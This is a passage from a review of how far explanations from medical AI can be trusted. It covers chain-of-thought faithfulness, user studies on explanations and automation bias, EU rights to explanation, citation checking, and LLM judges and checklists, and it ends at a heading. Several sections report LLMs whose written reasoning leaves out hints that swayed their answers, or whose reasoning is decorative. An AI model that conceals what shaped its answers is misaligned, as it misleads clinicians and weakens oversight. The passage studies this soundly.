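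An LLM that gives inconsistent answers can also score well by chance. In a question about a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer when the researchers removed the heart defect, so they counted the defect as a real reason. But it also changed its answer one of the three times they only reworded the question. Uncertain answers are more likely to be wrong and more likely to change after any edit, which could explain much of the difference between correct and incorrect answers. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that their score can be too high or too low, partly because other clues in a question may make up for the missing one.

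They also found that pairs of LLMs agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. This low overlap may mostly reflect which of several good reasons each LLM happened to list, and how it worded them, rather than different routes to the same answer. Even the concepts cited by a single LLM overlapped by only 3% to 14% from one attempt to the next.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) altered a clinical detail in the question and checked whether the written reasoning took account of it, a test that depends less on whether the answer changes. For example, when they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", the small LLM Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same drug. Across 11 LLMs, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in 72.9% of cases. Two clinicians found the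 original answer still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed, so keeping it was usually reasonable. But a careful reasoner would normally mention that the mountain sickness was now chronic.

The researchers also deleted, altered or reordered steps in the written reasoning of 14 LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that accuracy hardly changed. They call such reasoning *decorative* because the answer doesn't depend on it. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which also misrepresents how the LLM reached its answer. Most of the LLMs were small, and all the questions were multiple-choice. An LLM that can recall an answer immediately has little need for written steps, but it may depend on them for a harder problem. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) similarly distinguishes AI that shows its reasoning because the task requires it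 from AI that does so out of learned habit.

### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought should not count as an explanation without further tests. They consider an explanation faithful only if the answer depends on the steps it gives and no critical influence is missing, though it need not describe every computation. They worry that researchers already rely on chains of thought as if they met this standard. In their sample of 1,000 papers on the technique, 14 of the 35 medical papers did so.

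Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because an LLM carries out many computations in parallel and a short text has to leave most of them out. In their experiments, many explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests. In one of these, replacing the written reasoning with three dots often changed the answer, so the reasoning must have contributed to the original answer.

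Their most interesting experiment transplants the reasoning. They took reasoning that an LLM had written after seeing a hint, but which never mentioned the hint, and gave it to the LLM with the original question and no hint. They then calculated:

P(hinted answer | no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint, reasoning written without the hint)

The difference would be about zero if the reasoning had no effect on the answer. In most of their tests it was clearly above zero, so some of the hint's influence passed through the reasoning even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. This is good evidence that written reasoning is not always an afterthought. But it offers a GP little reassurance, because a hint can shape the whole argument she reads without appearing in it.

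Zaman and Srivastava also found that LLMs are more likely to mention a hint at least once if they get more attempts. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one small LLM had about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 explanations. But a GP normally reads one explanation. If each explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, but a GP who read only one would see no mention of it 87% of the time. For hints in the formatting of the question, extra attempts barely raised the small LLMs' chance of mentioning them. None of these experiments used medical advice.

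The critics have the better case on removal tests, since a step can be redundant without being false. If a planted hint changed the answer from right to wrong, the GP needs to know, whether the explanation that left it out is called "incomplete" or "unfaithful." Jiang and colleagues sensibly treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which allows for an explanation that is accurate in what it says but omits something important.

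Some of the missing information may exist in text that the user doesn't see. Many LLMs write a long working text before a shorter final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 such LLMs followed a misleading hint on general-knowledge and science questions. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the working text but not in the answer. In 11.8% they appeared in neither. The first figure ranged from about 20% to 95% across the LLMs. These figures are approximate, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. Still, a clinician who could read the working text would probably learn of some influences that the answer leaves out. Longer reasoning is not always more faithful, however. In a companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), the LLM with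 the longest reasoning ranked tenth of 12 for faithfulness.

### Can an unfaithful explanation still be a good argument?

Doctors and scientists often judge an argument without asking how its author came to believe the conclusion. A mathematician may guess a theorem before proving it, and the proof is just as valid. An AI's explanation can likewise be useful even if it doesn't show how the AI reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a system that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification is unfaithful, but a doctor can still check it. Similarly, a GP who confirms the woman's age, her weight and the label's rule has established that the dose is right, however the LLM arrived at it.

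This defence works when the reader can check every step and the steps together are enough to establish the answer. The evidence then comes from the reader's check, because LLMs can also write a fluent argument for a wrong answer, as the hint experiments show. Whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad in practice is a separate question.

The defence fails when the argument is sound but omits something, as the apixaban advice omitted the ibuprofen. A faithful explanation wouldn't necessarily have helped there, because the AI was never told about the ibuprofen. It would help if the AI had ignored an important fact it was given or relied on one it shouldn't have used.

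Reading arguments one at a time can also miss bias in an AI's choice of arguments. Massachusetts General Hospital warns that an AI might give a clinically appropriate explanation for each patient while its recommendations overall depend on insurance status or postcode. Suppose the case for an anticoagulant is finely balanced in 200 patients, half of them well insured. An AI recommends treatment for 60 of the well-insured patients and 40 of the others, with a reasonable argument each time. A reviewer could read all 200 arguments without finding a mistake, because either decision is defensible for each patient, and would see the bias only by comparing the two groups.

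An unfaithful explanation is also an unreliable guide to the LLM's answer in the next case. If the LLM cites the label's rule, a GP will expect it to apply that rule to other patients, and after a few correct answers she may stop looking up the label. But if the LLM recommends 2.5 mg for nearly every woman over 80, it will recommend too low a dose for one who weighs 75 kg and has healthy kidneys. The GP could catch the error by checking that patient's dose, but the earlier explanations have given her a reason not to.

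### What looking inside the model adds

Some researchers examine an LLM's internal computations directly. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a case in which an LLM had to suggest what else to ask a patient whose symptoms pointed to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The LLM suggested asking about disturbed vision. Researchers found that it produced this suggestion by way of an internal representation of pre-eclampsia, not directly from words in the question. When they suppressed that representation, the LLM's leading suggestion changed to asking about loss of appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis involving the bile ducts. This experiment is much better evidence of medical reasoning than a written explanation, but the paper concludes that it justifies trust only for that type of diagnosis in that type of case.

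Finding relevant information inside an LLM doesn't mean that the LLM uses it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave a small LLM 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of whom were in danger. Its answers identified only 65 of the 144. A simple classifier trained on the LLM's internal activity ranked a dangerous case above a harmless one about 98% of the time.

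That figure may exaggerate what the LLM had recognised. One physician wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier could sort 80% of the cases correctly just by telling the physician's writing from real patient messages.

The researchers also tried to correct the LLM's mistakes by altering its internal activity. Their most successful method made the LLM detect 19 of the 79 dangers it had missed, but also made it miss 4 of the 65 it had correctly detected. Another method, which adjusted internal features associated with danger, changed no answers. These techniques also require access to the LLM's parameters, so if a GP uses a commercial system, only its developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can apply them.

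## Do explanations help people tell good advice from bad?

Explanations can make people more accurate without helping them spot bad advice, because they may simply persuade people to follow an AI that is usually right. In a large experiment with lay people, an LLM's explanations did the most good when the AI was right and the most harm when it was wrong. There is less evidence on clinicians, and it shows little sign that explanations help them reject wrong advice. Explanations also have other uses, and European law gives patients a limited right to them.

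### Persuasion or better judgement?

An explanation helps with verification only if it raises people's acceptance of right advice more than their acceptance of wrong advice. People's average accuracy doesn't show whether it does. Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no treatment questions correctly, and a GP accepts 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. She will be right on 77% of the questions. If the AI adds explanations and she then accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, she will be right on 85%, although she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A notice that the AI is right nine times out of ten might have had the same effect. If the AI were right on only 40% of questions, the same explanations would lower her accuracy from 62% to 60%.

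To find out whether explanations improve people's judgement or just persuade them, researchers have to include wrong advice and report the results for it separately, as Chanda and colleagues did in their 2026 dermatology study. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers tested only correct advice, so the study doesn't show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. The last increase is small enough to be chance, and the average doesn't show whether the heat map helped anyone catch a mistake. The reviewers judged only eight of the studies they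 covered, about 16%, to have a low risk of bias.

### Four kinds of explanation for skin images

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared right and wrong advice directly. In the first of two experiments, 623 lay people each classified 12 skin images as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or nevus, an ordinary mole. An AI trained on skin images suggested a diagnosis for each image. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on ten of the 12.

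One group saw only the AI's diagnosis and how confident it was. The others saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the AI, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by an LLM. Overall, the AI raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but the average conceals two opposite effects:

| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
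| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| LLM's reasons | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Explanations that raised people's accuracy more when the AI was right also lowered it more when the AI was wrong. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, these changes in accuracy also measure how far people moved towards the AI's answer. Compared with the diagnosis alone, adding the LLM's reasons raised acceptance of right advice by 4.8 points and of wrong advice by 6.5, so the reasons did not help people tell the two apart. Neither increase was statistically significant by itself, but the overall gap in accuracy between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong was significantly wider with the LLM's reasons.

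People who saw the LLM's reasons still improved the most on average, by 7.7 points, because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects in the table stayed the same, an AI that was right on fewer than about 61% of images would have made them less accurate than they were without AI. Almost all of the improvement was on harmless moles, and accuracy hardly changed on melanomas, where a mistake is most dangerous.

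The researchers gave the LLM, GPT-4V, the image and the other AI's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked for the reasons. GPT-4V had no part in the diagnosis, so its explanations could not be faithful to how the diagnosis was made. It was also told to be brief and to list only criteria it was certain of, which left it little room to express doubt. In one case the other AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by writing that one half of the mole did not match the other, which is a real warning sign of melanoma. GPT-4V rarely invented features. More often it cited real criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly, which a lay person would find hard to challenge.

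Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, lay people gained about 9 to 12 points more from poorly rated LLM explanations than from poorly rated explanations of other kinds. They seem to have responded to the fluent text even when an expert would have found it of little use.

### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw 12 images of skin conditions, without any medical history, and typed their three most likely diagnoses. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without the AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 points with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by about two points at most, whichever explanation they saw.

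The accuracy scores are weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the physicians resisted the AI's errors. The physicians started at 11.5% accuracy, so their accuracy could not fall much, whereas the lay people started at about 70%. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have scored the same, so only those who started with the right diagnosis could lose points by following bad advice. If half of the physicians answered before seeing the AI, they made roughly 190 decisions in which the AI was wrong, and they would have started with the right diagnosis in only about 22 of them, spread over four kinds of explanation. Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a much better test of resistance.

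In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's view that clinicians compare an explanation with a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use the explanation to form a diagnosis. This is plausible in general, but these physicians' initial diagnoses were wrong nearly nine times out of ten.

The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, so both groups faced the same difficulty. More students than physicians were "deferential", meaning that they gave right answers only when the AI was right. Expertise may well explain this, but the measure also counts people as deferential if they ignore the AI and miss the same images for their own reasons. Less skilled people will therefore look more deferential even if the AI has no influence on them. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less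 accurate without AI, at 65.8% against 72.5%.

The LLM's reasons may even have hindered physicians. Those who saw only the AI's diagnosis improved by 25.8 points, while those who saw the LLM's reasons improved by 17.7, though the difference could be due to chance. But physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with the LLM's reasons (a correlation of 0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08). This could be useful in a clinic, because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can look something up or refer the patient.

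### Does it matter who answers first?

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the AI's advice. In half of the conditions, people answered first and then saw it. In the other half, they saw it from the start and then reconsidered with it hidden. Seeing the advice first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Among physicians who saw the LLM's reasons, it raised the deferential share by 19 points.

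In Columbia University's account, Xu describes the deference among physicians as particularly strong. However, after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, none of these increases was statistically significant, and people's final accuracy was about the same whether they saw the AI's diagnosis before or after giving their own. In the published abstract, which Stanford University reproduces, the researchers write only that seeing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears. Answering first is still a sensible habit, since it takes little effort.

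The experiments took place between March and September 2024, and GPT-4V is now several generations old. A current LLM would probably describe a mole more accurately. It might also detect that the diagnosis it was told to support did not fit the image, and flag the mismatch if its instructions allowed. But better writing could also make wrong advice more convincing. Only repeating the experiments with a current model would show which effect is larger.

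### When the explanation shows the flaw

An older study tested whether clinicians notice a flaw that the explanation makes visible. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. An AI rated the likelihood of each cause from the chest X-ray, and about half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas it had used.

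The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. One rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. A clinician who understood the map had good reason to ignore the rating, since low bone density is not a sign of pneumonia.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, clinicians were right about 73% of the time on their own. A reasonably accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. Biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not prevent the decline. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. Many may have taken the heat maps' coloured patches as a sign that the AI had examined the X-ray thoroughly.

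This result is a serious problem for the assumption in the FDA's fourth criterion that clinicians can catch errors by reviewing the basis for a recommendation. But the models were crude by current standards, and a heat map is a poor way to show that a model is relying on a patient's age. Clinicians might have found it much easier to reject a written explanation such as "pneumonia is likely because the patient is 84".

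### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations closer to the way dermatologists reason. The researchers trained an AI on images in which dermatologists had marked recognised features of melanomas and moles. Along with its diagnosis, the AI named the feature it detected with the highest confidence and showed where it was in the image. A dermatologist could look there and decide whether the feature was present.

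Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, first with only the AI's diagnosis and then with its explanations as well. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. Because they saw the same images both times, with the explanations always second, some of the gain may have come from seeing the images twice. The researchers think this unlikely, since studies of radiology images suggest that doctors remember them poorly, but people can benefit from practice without remembering a particular image.

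Chanda and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, but their counts allow a rough estimate. In one part of the study, 25 dermatologists made 400 diagnoses with AI advice alone and 400 with AI advice and explanations. Explanations raised the number of times they agreed with the AI from 342 to 355, and their accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which is about nine more right answers. Since there were only two possible diagnoses, each extra agreement added a right answer when the AI was right and removed one when it was wrong. The dermatologists therefore agreed with right advice about 11 more times and with wrong advice about two more times.

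Acceptance rose by three to four percentage points for both right and wrong advice, assuming the AI was right on about 86% of these images, as it was in the researchers' own test. The numbers are far too small to be conclusive, but they are at least as consistent with the explanations persuading people to accept advice as with helping them judge it. In an earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, similar explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses. Greater trust could make people more likely to accept advice whether it is right or wrong.

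The eye-tracking results also help explain which errors people catch. When the AI explained its advice, dermatologists fixed their gaze an average of 22.7 times on cases where they disagreed with it and 16.7 times on cases where they agreed. The difference was similar without explanations. Dermatologists apparently look more closely when the AI contradicts them, so a mistake that they and the AI both make is likely to get less scrutiny.

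### What could reconcile these results?

How often the AI was right accounts for much of the difference. If explanations mostly make people follow an AI more closely, they will raise average accuracy when it is usually right, as it was for Chanda's dermatologists and Xu's lay people, but will not protect against a biased model, as Jabbour found. Explanations may do more than persuade, but none of the three studies clearly shows that they helped people reject wrong advice.

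Whether the reader can check the explanation probably matters too. A dermatologist can look for the feature that the AI named. A lay person told that a mole has an irregular border can also look, but most moles are slightly irregular, and the suggestion may change what she sees. The clinicians in Jabbour's study could see that the heat map covered bone, but they had to work out what this implied about the AI.

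On this view, explanations should help most when they point readers to decisive evidence they can judge for themselves. An explanation of the 82-year-old woman's apixaban dose does this if it cites her age and weight, because the GP can then compare those two facts with the label. No label settles whether to prescribe her an anticoagulant at all, and on that question a fluent argument may make the GP more confident without adding much evidence.

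Explanations might also work better if they included the case against the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues suggest showing clinicians conflicting features when their diagnosis differs from the AI's. For lay people, they suggest making the AI's uncertainty explicit or showing similar images, which encourage comparison. The first two ideas seem promising, though the experiment did not test them. Similar images have weaker support because they also increased the harm from wrong advice, though less than the LLM's reasons did.

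### The general case against explanations as a safeguard

Two influential papers from 2021 argued that explanations could not do what regulators expected of them. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam pointed out that a heat map shows which part of an image influenced an AI's output, but not which feature in that part mattered. If the map covers part of a lung, a doctor who suspects pneumonia will probably assume that the AI responded to the same cloudy patch she noticed, and take the map as confirmation of her own reasoning. The AI may instead have responded to the edge of the heart or to a quirk of the scanner.

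They also argued that an explanation can itself be wrong. A GP who can't judge whether an AI's diagnosis is right usually can't judge whether the explanation describes the AI accurately either. A more recent review, *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, supports this concern, noting that some heat maps change substantially after small changes to an image.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care*, by Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen, distinguishes *interpretable* models from *explainable* ones, which people often confuse. An interpretable model follows a rule that people can read, like the one on the apixaban label. An explainable model is opaque, and a second, simpler program produces reasons for its outputs afterwards. That program can match the model's outputs well without using the same reasons, so its explanations give people only the appearance of understanding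 the model. It may also give quite different explanations for two similar patients.

Both papers recommended relying on thorough testing instead, which is closer to how regulators judge a drug. Their arguments are strong against using explanations to decide whether to trust an opaque system in a particular case, but weaker against explanations that a reader can check without knowing anything about the AI, such as a reference to a drug label. In 2021, most explanations of medical AI were heat maps or lists of influential factors, which seldom allowed such a check. An LLM can give reasons that a reader can check this way, although a persuasive paragraph of the kind GPT-4V wrote may be worse than a heat map.

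### What explanations are good for besides checking

A patient may need an explanation to contest a decision. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to rank referrals, and it gives the woman with atrial fibrillation a low priority. If the hospital tells her that the ranking was based on her never having had a fall, she can correct the record and ask for a new decision. She can do this without judging whether the system is accurate in general, as long as she knows which facts lowered her priority. An explanation that omits the decisive fact is of little use to her, however reasonable it sounds.

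A *counterfactual* explanation, which identifies a change in the facts that would have changed the result, suits this purpose well. The imaging review describes an experiment with 118 people in which counterfactual explanations produced better understanding, trust and satisfaction than two other kinds. The participants were not experts, and these ratings don't show whether anyone became better at catching errors.

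Informed consent requires a different explanation. Before the woman agrees to take apixaban, she should know what it is for, how likely it is to cause serious bleeding and what alternatives she has. Her GP can tell her all this without knowing how the AI reached its recommendation. She may also want to know that an AI contributed to the advice, and whether anyone has tested that AI on people like her. A description of the AI's computations would give her none of this.

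Developers probably benefit most from explanations of how a model works, because they can study thousands of cases and follow up what they find. A heat map centred on a patient's bones might puzzle a busy clinician, but a developer who saw the same pattern in hundreds of X-rays could test whether the model was really detecting age and then retrain it. The review of skin cancer detection describes a similar use, checking whether a model relies on the lesion or on irrelevant marks in the image. A misleading explanation does less harm here, since the developer treats it as a lead to investigate and no patient's treatment immediately depends on it.

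### What European law entitles patients to

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such decisions, the person can usually demand human intervention, give her view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case about credit scoring, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

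These rights will often not apply to medical advice, because a GP who considers an AI's recommendation and then decides for herself has not made a solely automated decision. It is less clear whether they apply when a GP approves whatever the AI recommends. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, also about credit scoring, the court held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. Patients might be able to make the same argument about medical AI, but the judgment does not settle this.

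Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a person makes the final decision. Someone whom the decision significantly affects, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the organisation using the AI to explain clearly the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only certain uses that the Act lists as high-risk. In health care, these include triage of emergency patients, decisions about eligibility for public health services, and risk assessment and pricing for health insurance. The right does not cover AI that counts as high-risk because it is part of a medical device, which includes many diagnostic systems. It also doesn't help a patient who consults a chatbot on her own, because no organisation has made a decision about her.

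The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Because Article 86 depends on that list, patients probably can't count on it before December 2027.

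The postponed duties include making high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and designing them so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. A developer could meet the transparency duty with explanations that users find clear and convincing, but Xu's results suggest that such explanations can worsen automation bias.

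## Can cited sources or a second AI do the checking?

Checking cited sources and using a second AI can both catch errors in medical advice, but each method misses many. When an automated checker compared medical statements in Google's AI-written search summaries with the pages they cited, it found no support for just over half of those it could score. A second AI catches fewer errors than its accuracy suggests, because AI systems often make the same mistakes. Neither method is good at finding omissions unless someone supplies a list of what the advice should contain.

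### What a citation can establish

A GP who follows up a citation can ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the sentence, whether it is good evidence, and whether it applies to her patient. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates similar questions and notes that a displayed citation often shows only that the source exists, and not always reliably. The apixaban label passes all four tests for the 82-year-old woman's reduced dose. If the weight in her record is out of date, the label is still sound evidence, but the cited rule may not apply to her.

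An LLM that doesn't look anything up can invent a reference, because it generates a plausible author and title the same way it generates any other text. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* reported the problem in 2023. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of ten topics in neurological intensive care, also tested LLMs without retrieval, so its results don't carry over to tools that search for documents first. A made-up source is the easiest citation fault to catch, because a reader can search for the title.

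Checking whether a source supports a sentence takes longer than checking that the source exists. SourceCheckup, a test described in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, compared LLMs' medical statements with the sources they cited. Some statements were not fully supported, even when the links worked and the LLM had retrieved the documents.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports how often citations support the statements in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The researchers collected 3,474 overviews on medical questions and split them into 24,060 statements. About a fifth of the statements were factual but had no citation. Roughly half had citations that an automated checker could score, and it found support for 47.1% of these. When the uncited factual statements are added to the scored ones, about a third had a citation that supported them. A reader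 who wanted evidence for the unsupported statements would have had to find it herself, though those statements weren't necessarily false.

A tool can make this check quicker by quoting the exact words it relies on. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well LLMs do this for clinical claims. Most of the quotations supported the claim at least partly, and few contradicted it. But the share of claims with full support ranged from 33.8% to 79.0%, depending on the LLM. In some failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim and the LLM had added the rest. For example, an answer might quote the label's weight criterion correctly and then add that the lower dose will halve the patient's risk of bleeding. A reader who sees that the quotation is genuine may accept the addition too.

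AI systems did the scoring in both studies, and when an LLM is asked whether a source supports a statement, its answer may depend on whether the statement is true. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) tested this with 1,444 statements that agreed with the radiology report but cited a passage that did not support them. General-purpose LLMs accepted between 58.7% and 90.4% of these citations, while smaller checkers trained for the task accepted between 0% and 38.7%. A GP who asks a chatbot to confirm a citation may therefore get a "yes" because the chatbot classes the claim as true, even if the source does not support it.

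A source can fully support a sentence and still be poor evidence, such as a small trial or an outdated guideline. Even excellent evidence may come from people unlike the patient. If a trial enrolled hardly anyone over 80, a GP has to judge how far its results apply to a woman of 82.

### Why citations miss omissions

Each citation is attached to a sentence, so there is no citation to check for anything the advice leaves out. The apixaban advice could cite the label after every sentence, with full support each time, and still omit the label's warning about ibuprofen. That warning is a few pages further on, so a GP who opened the label to confirm the dose would see it only if she kept reading.

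*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* addresses the errors that remain in retrieval-augmented answers by checking each fact individually. This can make the sentences in an answer more reliable, but it doesn't identify what the answer leaves out. Omissions could even become more common if developers used citation support as their main measure of quality, because the simplest way to raise that score is to delete whatever is hard to support.

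### How an AI judge works

Developers and researchers increasingly use one LLM to evaluate another's answers. The LLM judge receives the question, the answer, a rubric (a set of scoring instructions) and sometimes a reference answer written by a doctor. It returns a score, often with a brief justification. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between LLM judges and experts in many settings, though reliability varied substantially with the task, the rubric and the model.

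It is much easier for a judge to compare an answer with a doctor's than to assess it using only its own medical knowledge. The NOHARM judge, for example, only had to match each answer to a list of actions that physicians had already rated. A GP's patient has no such list, so a judge checking advice for her has to work out what the advice should have been.

LLM judges without an answer key can disagree badly. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small LLMs read the same answers to mental health questions and record whether each answer advised managing symptoms at home, seeing a clinician, or getting tests or a specialist's opinion. Their average agreement was a Cohen's kappa of 0.118, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two judges' labels even led to opposite, statistically significant conclusions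 about whether patients who gave few details were more likely to be told to see a clinician. Larger LLMs would probably agree more, but a researcher who had used only one of these judges would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

### A jury of five models

Using several judges is an obvious remedy. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, describe a system that works in three steps:

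1. An LLM answers a medical question.
2. Five LLMs, working separately, each score the answer from 0 to 1 for seven kinds of harm, such as false information, false reassurance and needless cost. This takes 35 calls per answer.
3. For each kind of harm, the system takes the median of the five scores. If any median reaches 0.4, it flags the answer as critical.

The researchers ran it on 2,849 answers by Ministral-14B, a fairly small LLM. The jury flagged 13.4% of answers to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 9.0% of answers to Indian entrance exam questions, and 2.9% of answers about research abstracts. No physicians rated the answers, so nobody knows how many flagged answers were harmful or how many harmful ones the jury missed.

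One flagged answer suggests that false alarms are a problem. The question described a 14-year-old girl who had returned from Indonesia with fever, constipation followed by diarrhoea, an enlarged liver and spleen, and a salmon-coloured rash. Ministral-14B answered that the likely cause was the typhoid bacterium, which is the textbook diagnosis. Four of the five jurors scored the answer between 0.5 and 0.7 for false or incomplete information, and two wrote that typhoid was not the most likely cause. The fifth juror was Ministral-14B, which had also written the answers, and only its score was below the threshold. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa acknowledge that the flag may be a false positive.

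Using the median protects the verdict from one or two unusual scores, but not from a mistake that three jurors share. The threshold probably added to the false alarms, since the jurors were told that scores up to 0.5 were acceptable. Omissions also received less attention than they might have, because the researchers left a specific question about them out of the standard instructions, although the definition of informational harm mentioned incomplete information.

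### Checking against a list from outside the answer

A checklist can reveal omissions in an answer because it comes from a separate source. In *VeriDx*, Cao and Chen (2026) built a verifier of this kind for lung diseases. They used 2,563 guidelines and reference documents to produce a profile of each disease, which physicians reviewed. Each profile lists the disease's typical picture, findings for and against it, conditions that resemble it, essential tests, and what a doctor should establish before settling on the diagnosis.

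When an LLM suggests a disease, VeriDx finds the matching profile and marks each item as satisfied, unresolved or violated. For a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs), for instance, the LLM should also address imaging and other causes of breathlessness. If the record contains nothing about an item, VeriDx marks it as unresolved instead of assuming that the finding is absent. It can then make limited changes, such as adding a test or a possible diagnosis, but it may remove a diagnosis only if there is explicit evidence against it.

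Cao and Chen tested VeriDx on 188 difficult real cases that revealed their information in three stages, as a hospital admission would. These are the scores for GPT-5.5, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | GPT-5.5 alone | VeriDx without disease profiles | Full VeriDx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising the possible diagnoses | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Planning tests | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Final diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
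| Treatment plan | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.66 |

Most of the improvement disappeared when the AI reviewed its work without the profiles. Profiles that specialists wrote did only slightly better than ones an LLM extracted from guidelines. The gains were similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

An LLM judge scored how well the answers matched specialists' notes on each case, so the scores are only as reliable as that judge. Final diagnoses also improved much less than test planning did. A verifier that adds standard tests will match more of a specialist's list, although the judge was also told to penalise unnecessary tests.

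If the checklist for the woman on apixaban included "painkillers bought without a prescription", that item would show as unresolved and her GP would know to ask about it. But someone has to add the item and choose the right checklist. *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* describes a similar system for reviewing medical records, in which experts select the guideline because the LLM was poor at suggesting one.

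### Judges that overlook omissions

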